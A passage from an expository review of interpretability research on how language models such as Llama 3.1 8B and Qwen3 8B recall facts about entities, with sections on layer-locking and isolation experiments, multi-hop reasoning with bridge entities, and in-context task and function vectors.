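Edits to many different layers can change what a model answers about a subject, so no single layer seems to hold the fact. This doesn't settle how many layers take part when the model recalls it. Hochman and colleagues searched for the set of layers that must process a subject's name before the model can give a particular fact about that subject. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single-token answer.

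They call such a set a minimal attribute-computation path. The layers in it are enough to produce the answer, but the model no longer produces that answer if any of them is dropped. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths, so a minimal path is not necessarily the shortest one.

### Lock: freezing the name

In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", every layer normally updates the states at "Angela Merkel". The lock operation ends these updates at a chosen layer *ℓ* by copying the name's states from there into every later layer:

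$$O^{(e,\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(e,\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Here $O^{(e,\ell)}$ is the output of layer *ℓ* at the positions of the entity *e*. All other positions are computed as usual. In layer 20, attention at "is" can still read the name, but it reads the output from layer *ℓ*.

If the lock comes too early, the model gives a generic answer such as "The". Hochman and colleagues moved the lock up one layer at a time until the model answered "German" again. They call that layer $\ell_{attr}$, and in their worked example it is layer 9. After it, the model can answer this question without processing the name further.

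### Isolate: leaving layers out

Lock doesn't show whether all the layers up to 9 are necessary. The isolate operation tests this by letting only chosen layers work on Merkel's name and giving the other layers a different person. The replacement states come from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", since the replacement must be the same type of entity, with the same number of tokens in the same positions. To test layers 4 and 8, the experimenter sets the inputs at the name as follows:

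| Layer | Input at the name |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Bill Gates, saved from his own run |
| 4 | The initial token vectors of "Angela Merkel" |
| 5–7 | Bill Gates |
| 8 | The output of layer 4 |
| 9 and above | The output of the layer before, as usual |

The skipped layers hold states for Gates instead of Merkel, so they can only pull the answer towards "English". If they held Merkel's states, "is" could collect information about her there, and those layers would still contribute.

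The search for a path starts from Merkel's token vectors and tries the longest jump first, feeding them straight into layer 9, then layer 8, and so on. At layer 5 the model still answers "English". At layer 4 it answers "German", so layer 4 becomes the first step. The search then starts again from the output of layer 4, and the longest jump that works leads to layer 8. A jump works only if the model answers "German" both when the later layers update the name as usual and when the name is frozen from layer 9 on. The search stops once freezing the name after the latest step gives the right answer.

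This search is greedy, meaning it takes the longest jump at each step and never revisits that choice. It can miss a path that starts with a shorter jump but needs fewer steps overall.

### Early and mostly unbroken paths

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the path ends | 4.6 of 32 | 8.0 of 36 |
| Average steps, counting the initial vectors as one | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
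| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For most facts, the name has to pass through several layers, all in the first quarter of the model, but some facts take until layer 15 or even 20. The paper's title calls the process "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. Qwen's paths skip two layers on average, while Llama's skip less than one, and two-thirds of Llama's paths skip none. Llama's paths end at layer 4.6 on average, so they could have had 6.6 steps, counting layer 0 and the initial vectors, but they have 5.9.

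Hochman and colleagues also compared different kinds of facts. A broad relation, such as the continent of a place, sometimes took fewer layers than a specific one, such as a company's headquarters. But the order of difficulty differed between the two models and between the first path and the alternative.

Isolate treats each layer as a unit, so the search doesn't show whether a layer's effect comes from attention or the MLP. That could matter for comparing the two models, because Choe and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen differ in this respect.

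### What "sufficient" means

Lock leaves the layers below $\ell_{attr}$ untouched, so later tokens can also get information from the name at those layers. Hochman and colleagues ran four more tests to find out whether the state at the end of the path is enough by itself. Each test puts Merkel's state from the end of the path, or Gates's states, into different layers at the name. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model then failed to give the right answer.

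| Test | Merkel's final path state | Gates | Llama, first / alternative path | Qwen, first / alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation knockout | Nowhere above the end of the path | All layers above it | 99.5% / 95.0% | 99.4% / 94.4% |
| Downstream injection | All layers above the end of the path | All layers up to it | 44.5% / 76.6% | 56.1% / 76.9% |
| Path and continuation | Path layers and all layers above | Skipped layers only | 34.5% / 48.3% | 53.2% / 64.6% |
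| Global broadcast | All layers | Nowhere | 37.0% / 62.0% | 62.7% / 78.7% |

The knockout runs the path normally and then overwrites its result. The model loses almost every answer, so it must still be reading the name in layers above the end of the path. Downstream injection shows that the final state alone is enough for only about half the facts. For the others, the model also relies on the name's states from earlier layers.

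Some of these failures may come from the tests themselves. In downstream injection, "is" picks up information about Gates in the early layers, and that information may outweigh what it later receives about Merkel. Global broadcast removes Gates entirely, but it gives the lowest layers a state that normally exists only in higher layers, and they may not process it well.

A path layer can change the name's state for the next path layer, or it can be a place where later tokens read the name. To separate these two roles, Hochman and colleagues gave each path layer Gates's states as input but restored its correct output at the name. If the model still answered correctly, no later token had needed to read Merkel at that layer. In Llama, 50% of the first paths had at least one layer where later tokens did need to read Merkel, and these paths were longer than the others (7.4 steps against 4.4). Among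 the alternative paths, 81% had such a layer.

In about 15% of all paths, later tokens needed correct information from the name as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues didn't expect this, because no layer could have retrieved the fact by then. Perhaps later tokens pick up part of the name there and the model retrieves the fact at their positions. Lock would allow this, since it freezes only the name. The early average for Llama is also close to layers 2 to 5, where, according to Busigin and Pinter, Llama 2 7B finishes joining the pieces of a word. So for some facts, the state at $\ell_{attr}$ may contain little more than who the person is, and later layers at "is" may supply the language.

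Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to test whether the person's identity can be read from the path, using names of more than one token. They inserted the state from each path layer into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of the first paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and for even fewer alternative paths. They conclude that a model can recall a fact without passing through a state from which the name can be detected.

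However, the low rate is only weak evidence that identity is missing, because writing out every token of a name is harder than telling one person from another. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) used cluster analysis to test whether mentions of the same entity have similar states in five models. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9 on metrics comparable to precision and recall. The paper also located identity information in a small linear subspace in early layers. A state could identify Merkel well enough for the model to select her mother tongue even if Patchscopes can't generate her name from it.

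### Alternative paths

To find alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues removed the upper limit and let the search jump as far as the last layer. The resulting paths end much deeper, partly because of how the two searches work. The first can't go beyond $\ell_{attr}$, while the second takes the longest jump that works, so it picks a deep layer even where an earlier one would do. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the model tends to use the shorter path.

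The alternative paths do show that layers far apart can do interchangeable work on the same fact. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a first path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35% of prompts in Llama and 33% in Qwen. In some hybrids, several layers of one path replaced a single layer of the other.

The Gates states could have distorted the paths, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them, giving each skipped layer Merkel's state from the most recent path layer instead. The first paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 steps instead of 5.91 in Llama and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in Qwen, so their length doesn't come from having to overcome information about Gates. The alternative paths also kept roughly the same number of steps but ended deeper, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. Layers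 27–30 appeared in 9–15% of Llama's paths, up from 1–3%. The depth of an alternative path therefore depends heavily on what the skipped layers receive.

Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses these deeper layers to process names in normal runs or whether they are "degenerate remnants of the training process". The deepest ones are unlikely to matter in normal runs. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped states between pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" in four models, including Llama 3 8B. Replacing the state at one name with the state at the other switched the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Tokyo", in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% in late layers. Success in the lowest layers is expected, since a swap there is almost the same as editing the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the drop came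 around layers 20 to 22 of 32. By then the model had already moved the information needed for the answer to the end of the prompt, so further work on the name in layers 27–30 would come too late to affect it.

The alternative paths in the middle layers could be backups like those seen in self-repair, but a successful search doesn't establish that either. The same problem arises in the search for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are enough to perform a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search can return structurally different circuits that are functionally interchangeable. The inputs can affect which circuit it returns.

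One reason is that many tests check only whether the top answer stays the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a theorem about this for models whose components add up roughly linearly. For example, if "German" leads every other answer by at least 2 logits, and replacing one set of components with another changes each logit by less than 1, "German" stays on top however little the two sets overlap. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so it can't show that real models contain them, but it does show how easily a test of the top answer could accept both. Hochman and colleagues use such a test, so two of their paths can count as equivalent because both give "German", even if they build different representations of Merkel.

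Some features may also lack redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for animacy (whether something is living or non-living), then searched for another. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models, though a larger or more scattered one could exist.

### One fact and all the others

The average of 4.6 layers in Llama covers only the fact each prompt asks about. It doesn't show that the model has finished collecting facts about Merkel by then, because her profession might need more layers than her mother tongue. Even her mother tongue could become clearer after the model has enough to answer correctly.

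In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) probed the same Llama model for 42 kinds of facts. For each kind, they trained a linear map from the state at the last token of the name to the model's output vector for the first token of the answer. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well its output vector matched the map's result. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct token, so it is 1 if that token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

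For people, the score rose from 0.44 before the first layer to 0.70 at layer 28 of 32. It peaked at layer 24 for companies, layer 28 for films and layer 32 for buildings, but at only layer 8 for programming languages. In a second dataset, limited to facts that the model could state correctly, the languages a person speaks were easiest to decode at layer 16.

So facts are still hard to read at the depth where the name needs no further processing, and most become clearer over another ten or twenty layers. The two results don't conflict, since a model may be able to use a fact that a linear probe reads poorly. But by Agarwal's measure, the name stops mattering around layer 20 to 22, so the gains that Ravfogel and colleagues found after that come too late to help with the answer to a prompt of this kind. As with the attributes rate, part of the late rise may instead reflect the form of the test,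 because the probe tests for the answer's output vector. Training a separate map for each layer should correct for much of this.

The best depth for probing also varies with the type of feature. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 did well on surface properties such as tense in early layers, but did best on more abstract properties such as truth in the middle layers.

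### A build-up with no point of completion

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) describes an entity's representation as the product of a smooth, iterative process, with no clear point at which it is complete. This appears to contradict the view that the process ends early.

Their main experiment tests whether a model can write out a whole name from the state at its last token. They take that state from one layer, insert it at the start of a new run in place of a token's initial vector, and follow it with a vector trained, separately for each layer, to make the model produce the name. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, the model reproduced 33% of names exactly from the last token's initial vector and 64% from states in the middle layers. With random three-token sequences instead of names, the best result was 9%, so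 the model seems to combine the tokens of a name in a way that it doesn't combine arbitrary tokens. The score counts only exact matches, so "Yangon" is a mistake for "Rangoon", although it is the same city.

The claim about completion comes from two smaller tests in the appendix. In the first, Morand and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the name's state with the states and sublayer outputs at different depths of Phi-2. No layer stood out as the main source. They show the result for one sentence, about a Portuguese footballer, and describe it as typical. In the second, they set the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time to zero and measured how similar the name's state remained to the original. This made a difference only in the first layer.

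Neither test measures facts. Suppose that "her mother tongue is German" has its own direction in Merkel's state, and that its component there is a tenth of the state's length. Removing that component completely would leave a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.1^2}$, or about 0.995, with the original state, so the state would look intact. Zeroing one sublayer at a time also can't distinguish gradual build-up from redundancy, and neither can deleting single layers. Morand and colleagues suggest that dropout in training may have encouraged redundant circuits, though self-repair also occurs in models trained without it.

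A smooth build-up across layers can also produce the endpoints that Hochman and colleagues measured. Suppose every layer adds 0.5 to the name's state along a "German" direction, and the model answers correctly once the total reaches 2.5. With Lock, five layers would then count as sufficient for the fact, although the fifth layer added no more than the others. A fact that needed a total of 5 would take ten layers. The endpoint is the layer where the total is first large enough to answer one question. The measured endpoints range from the first few layers to layer 20, which fits a smooth build-up better than a single depth at which the model finishes processing the name.

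This makes it hard to defend a distinct middle stage for entities, at least one with boundaries. In Llama, the average fact is usable at about the depth where the model may still be joining the pieces of the name, a step Lad and colleagues assign to detokenization. Many facts also keep becoming more readable well past the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues expect the model to be turning features into a prediction. A looser version is still defensible, in which the middle layers make many facts about an entity clearer, even though a particular question may need only a few early layers of processing at the name.

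On such a prompt, the middle layers also do some of their work at tokens other than the name. Agarwal copied the state at the last token of a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. When the state was copied in the middle layers, the model often answered "French", applying the new relation to the original country. At the best layer of each model, this happened in 79–86% of cases, while the model gave the copied prompt's answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%. In Llama 3 8B, the relation began to control the answer from the last token at about layer 10, and the country began to at about layer 20. Between those layers, the last token holds a usable task feature, the relation to apply, but has not yet taken in the entity.

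## Questions that chain several facts

Agarwal's prompts name a country and ask for one fact about it. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" never names the state, so to work out the answer, a model has to combine two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity and each fact a hop, so this is a two-hop question. If a model answers it without first writing "Texas", they call this latent multi-hop reasoning.

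Questions that chain several facts test whether layers build features in order. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by combining two facts, a model must identify the state as Texas before it can look up the capital. "Texas" should then appear at a lower layer than "Austin", and replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state should change the answer. If "Austin" appears first, either the model reached the answer without first identifying Texas or the decoding method gave the wrong layer for one of the two.

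The model could do both lookups at "Dallas", because the words "the capital of the state containing" come before it and the hidden state there can already include the whole question. The model could also find Texas at "Dallas" and Austin at "is", so experimenters examine both positions.

### The bridge before the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from the public database Wikidata. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they removed questions the model could answer without the song's title ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They compared a few hundred questions the model answered correctly with a few hundred it got wrong even though it gave the right answer for each fact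 separately.

They used Patchscopes to find the entities, inserting the state from each layer into every layer of a second prompt. They sampled three continuations for each insertion and counted the entity as present if any of them named it. They could decode the bridge from the last token of the song's title in 41–78% of cases. The table gives the average layer at which they could first decode the bridge from the title and the answer from the end of the prompt.

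| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct / failed questions | Answer, correct / failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The bridge appeared before the answer in every model. Biran and colleagues also report that the bridge generally appeared later in questions the model got wrong, which would leave fewer layers for the second lookup. This delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

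When the models answered correctly, MLP sublayers at the end of the prompt promoted the predicted token to the top rank more often than attention sublayers did, in all six models. For single facts, Geva and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. An additional lookup by late MLPs would explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models.

One set of numbers in the paper fits this account less well. Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge at the last token of the prompt. In three of the four Llama models, it first appeared there later on average than the answer did, for instance at layer 18.2 against 16.9 in Llama 2 13B. If the model brought "John Lennon" to the last token and then looked up his spouse there, the order should be the other way round. (Each average covers only the questions where the entity could be decoded, so the two averages don't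 cover quite the same questions.)

### Giving a late state to early layers

If the bridge is ready only at layer 12, the model has to find the spouse with the layers above 12, which may not contain the fact. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They saved a state from one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between processed it again. For example, a state from layer 15 inserted at layer 5 passes through layers 6 to 15 again and can pick up any facts those layers supply.

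Back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. In Llama 3 8B, it worked for 47% of them at the end of the prompt and 39% at the song's title. The end of the prompt worked better in all four Llama models.

These rates assume the best choice of layers, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs to try. Some successes may be luck, since a disturbed model will sometimes change its answer to the right one. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers, but this only means that for each answer, at least one pair left it intact. They don't present back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, a success shows that the model had the necessary knowledge and could reach it with another pass through its layers.

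### Replacing Texas with California

The order in which entities appear can't show that the answer depends on the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested for this dependence using the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that approximates their output using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences others and the output. They grouped related features by hand.

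In the graph for the Dallas question, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened those that promote capitals but hardly affected the Texas features. In this example, the entity and the task have separate features that the model combines late.

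They then inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question asked about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger injection. This is good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital. But Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. They also say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

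A larger test suggests that the Dallas example isn't a rare exception. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) drew attribution graphs for 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. Another language model grouped the features and found a group for the bridge in 97 cases. Its input included the question, which may have led it to label loosely related features "Texas". However, suppressing the bridge features lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it, including on questions Gemma had got wrong.

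Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, located the bridge by layer and token in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They used the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another Anthropic paper, introduced. The logit lens treats a state as if the model were about to output it. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

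This matrix records how, on average over many texts, a small change to the state at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the final state at that token and later ones. It can therefore detect a word that the model may use later, such as "Texas" at the token "Dallas", even if that word would be a poor continuation now.

Gemma answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly. In those 25, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct state among its top five words at the city's name from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Neither lens ever ranked a wrong state in its top five at that token. Zahedi and colleagues then removed the part of the vector at the city's name that lay along the "Texas" direction and added four times as much along "California". Such swaps worked best at layer 21, where they produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs. Copying the whole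 vector from a question about a city in the other state worked about as often. Swapping the city's direction instead of the state's worked for only 65%.

This matches Lad and colleagues' feature stage better than most of the evidence on single facts does. "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" well before the midpoint, and it can still change the answer at layer 21, where the lens's top word at the end of the prompt is still "Illinois". The model has built an entity feature that later computation can use, but it has made little visible progress towards the answer.

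Texas also becomes readable at the end of the prompt, from about layer 23, and the capital follows at layer 27. Swapping the state at the last token gave the new capital for at most 8% of pairs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city's name and doesn't use the one at the end. If they are right, no lookup happens at the last token, even though the state becomes readable there before the capital, as a lookup would require. The failed swap isn't conclusive, because adding the "California" direction at the last token late in the model also pushes the model to say "California", as it did on the Dallas question. This could hide an effect on the capital.

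### Answers that appear before the bridge

Two-hop questions have only one bridge entity, so they are a weak test of whether a model works through a chain in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists every intermediate fact. They tested GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers), and their main analysis kept questions for which the model got both the final answer and each separate fact right. This left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama, but only 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J.

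They applied Patchscopes with Biran and colleagues' settings at the last token of the subject (the entity named in the question) and at the last token of the question. If the model resolves one hop after another, the first bridge should appear at the subject before the final answer appears at the end. These are the average layers at which each first appeared:

| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
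|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The two-hop averages show the expected order, with the bridge before the answer, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. In four-hop questions, Llama's final answer appears at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. At the last token alone, Llama's four-hop chain is completely reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

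When the answer is compared with the first bridge, however, the average order is inverted in only one of the six rows, and GPT-J's four-hop questions show a clear gap in the expected direction. Liu and colleagues also counted individual Llama questions in which both entities could be decoded. The answer came strictly before the first bridge in 70% of four-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 37% of two-hop questions. The inversion is therefore more common in longer chains, but it also occurs in many two-hop questions, although the average doesn't show it.

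### Broad recall, then selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment and extraction. They propose that early layers recall a broad range of facts with varying probability, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. In their account, the early recall happens both at the subject and at the last tokens of the question, where the accumulated context can bring up a likely answer directly. They compare the recall at these last tokens to intuition.

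They write the probability of the correct answer as a sum over possible routes. In simplified notation, for a question with *n* hops:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx p_{\text{hops}}\, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n + p_{\text{direct}}\, d + \dots$$

Here $p_{\text{hops}}$ and $p_{\text{direct}}$ are the probabilities that the model takes each route, $q_i$ is the probability that hop *i* succeeds, *d* is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer, and the dots stand for all other routes. Direct recall could matter more in long chains because the product of the hop probabilities shrinks as hops are added. If each hop succeeds with a probability of 0.8, a two-hop chain succeeds with a probability of 0.64 and a four-hop chain with 0.41. A direct association doesn't become less reliable merely because the question has more hops. Liu and colleagues don't estimate the terms, so the formula describes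 their hypothesis without testing it.

The test was a patching experiment that added noise to the subject's vectors in one run, copied single activations from that run into a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama, early activations at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than those at the subject. In both models, disturbing attention at the last token in deep layers had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, as expected if attention selects the answer there.

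This gives only limited support to the idea of early recall at the last token. Llama's averages show the inversion, but its early states at the last token have little effect on the answer. Those states matter most in GPT-J, whose averages don't show the inversion. The patch also doesn't identify what the early state contains. Since the two runs differ only in the noise on the subject, an effect at the last token means that some information about the subject has already reached that token and affects the answer. That information could be the final answer or just the subject's identity.

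The success of back-patching is also consistent with both accounts. Biran and colleagues take it as a sign that the model resolved the bridge entity too late. According to Liu and colleagues, back-patching works because a late state gives early layers more of the later facts in the chain, which those layers had failed to recall.

### Noise, shortcuts and first use

Decoding from early layers is noisy, and recording the first success makes the noise worse. Patching each state into 32 layers, three times each, gives 96 chances to name the entity. Suppose Patchscopes produces a particular country by chance once in 400 attempts. The state from a given layer then has a $1 - (399/400)^{96}$, or about 21%, chance of at least one hit, and the first hit comes at around the fifth layer on average. So a common answer could appear very early even if the state contains nothing about it.

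Liu and colleagues recognize the problem and use two filters. Both measure how similar in meaning each generated text is to the original question. The global filter discards the least similar 90% of texts across the whole dataset, and the local filter keeps the most similar 10% for each question. For Llama's four-hop questions, the results were:

| Filter | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
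|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| Global | 5.93 | 5.76 |
| Local | 5.88 | 5.10 |

The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with the local filter and 0.2 with the global one. The filters can also miss the relevant errors, since a text about a wrongly guessed country may still resemble a question about countries. Counting how often a wrong answer of the same type appears equally early, as Zahedi and colleagues did with wrong states, would be more informative.

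Even when the answer really is present early, the model may have reached it by a shortcut. "What is the main language of the country where the author of Hamlet was born?" has three hops, but "language" and "Hamlet" alone suggest "English". A model that knows every fact in the chain can still answer this way, so the questions that Liu and colleagues kept can include such cases. Their account allows for this, since direct recall is one of its routes. But then the inversion may show only that the model can bypass the chain on some questions, not how it proceeds when it can't.

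In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without combining the facts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer without the subject. On the remaining questions, they measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing down the entity that links them. Across models, this rate was about a third of the rate on a comparable set of questions chosen without these precautions.

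The best models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combined the facts in only about 8% of cases overall, but in 83–85% when the bridge was a country. When the bridge was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the rate was 6–7%. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also decoded the bridge more often when it was a country. When GPT-4o could write out the intermediate step, it succeeded in 93% of cases. Yang and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from writing down the bridge. Once "1984" is in the text, it has its own token, and the model can process it from the first layer on.

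Models do sometimes reason in two hops without an obvious shortcut, but a model may do so reliably for one kind of bridge and hardly at all for another. An average over a mixed set of questions, such as those in MQuAKE, could combine results from several ways of answering. Yang and colleagues say that Biran and colleagues overlooked associations between subject and answer. That criticism is a little harsh, since the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" was meant to detect them, but this filter can miss an association that only the full question triggers.

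The first layer where a decoder finds an entity may not be the first layer where the model uses it. In the same model, the Jacobian lens finds "Texas" 15 layers earlier than the logit lens does. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the output instead, because it is trained to match the output. Patchscopes can also detect an entity too early, because the layers after the insertion might complete a hop themselves, turning a state that contains "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin".

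Zahedi and colleagues' results for cities outside the US show how far order and use can diverge. At the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, which they note is what a memorized link between city and capital would produce. Yet swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer to the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. The model can evidently use the country to find the capital, although a decoder at the last token shows no sign of that order. (The swap adds a strong signal, so it doesn't prove that the model relies on the country to the same extent when left alone.)

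Liu and colleagues didn't swap individual bridges in their four-hop questions. If replacing the second or third bridge in the middle layers changed the final answer to match, the model would have to be using the chain, no matter how early the answer could be decoded. If the answer stayed the same, but the same swap worked on a shorter question about the same entity, direct recall would be the more likely explanation.

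## How worked examples become a representation of the task

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" states the task, whereas a prompt made of worked examples only illustrates it. In "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", only the two complete pairs indicate that the next word should be an antonym. The first pair alone would also fit "name another temperature", but the second rules that out. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

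A model could do this without representing the task, by finding the example most similar to "big", which is "tall → short", and working out an answer by analogy with that pair. Or it might first reduce the examples to a task feature, something like "give the antonym", and then apply that to "big". If such a feature exists, an experimenter should be able to copy it from this prompt into one without examples, and the model should then produce antonyms.

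### Task vectors

Two groups reported in October 2023 that this works. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, divide the computation into two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = A(S)$$

Here *T* is the whole model, *S* the examples and *x* the query, such as "big". The first *L* layers compute a task vector θ from the examples, and the remaining layers apply it to the query.

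In an ordinary run, the state at the last arrow can already contain information about the query, and later layers can still attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues removed both complications. They ran the model on examples with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and saved the state at the last arrow after layer *L*. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one. If the model now answers "Yellow", the saved state must have supplied the task rather than the answer, because it contained nothing about corn.

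They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter manipulation, grammar, translation and facts, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the task vector preserved 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt, while models given the query alone reached only 10–20%. The table shows two of the tasks.

| Model (layers) | Antonyms: query alone | Task vector | With examples | "go → going": query alone | Task vector | With examples |
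|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (32) | 33% | 74% | 70% | 0% | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 13B (40) | 19% | 74% | 80% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| LLaMA 30B (60) | 37% | 76% | 82% | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 34% | 72% | 74% | 0% | 86% | 96% |

The "-ing" task is the cleaner test because models never produced the "-ing" form without examples, whereas they often continue "happy →" with "sad" even without them. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if its accuracy is close to the accuracy with examples and higher than with the query alone. By that standard, LLaMA 13B forms a vector for "-ing" forms, but Pythia 2.8B doesn't form one for English-to-Spanish translation, where accuracy was 26% with the vector and 76% with examples.

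The patch worked best at an intermediate layer. This layer was similar in the three LLaMA models, although the largest has almost twice as many layers as the smallest.

Hendel and colleagues also left the examples in place and inserted the vector from a conflicting task. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense but the vector came from the "-ing" task, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So even when later layers have access to the examples, they rely mostly on the state at the arrow. Because the patch replaces that whole state, it doesn't show which part carries the task or which components produced that part.

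### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. For each head *j* in layer *ℓ*, they first averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for one task *t*, giving $\bar a^{t}_{\ell j}$. This average should keep what the prompts have in common and lose the individual words. They then gave the model a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "hot → short, tall → cold, big →", from which it can't easily infer the task. In that run, they replaced the head's output with the average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer *y* rose:

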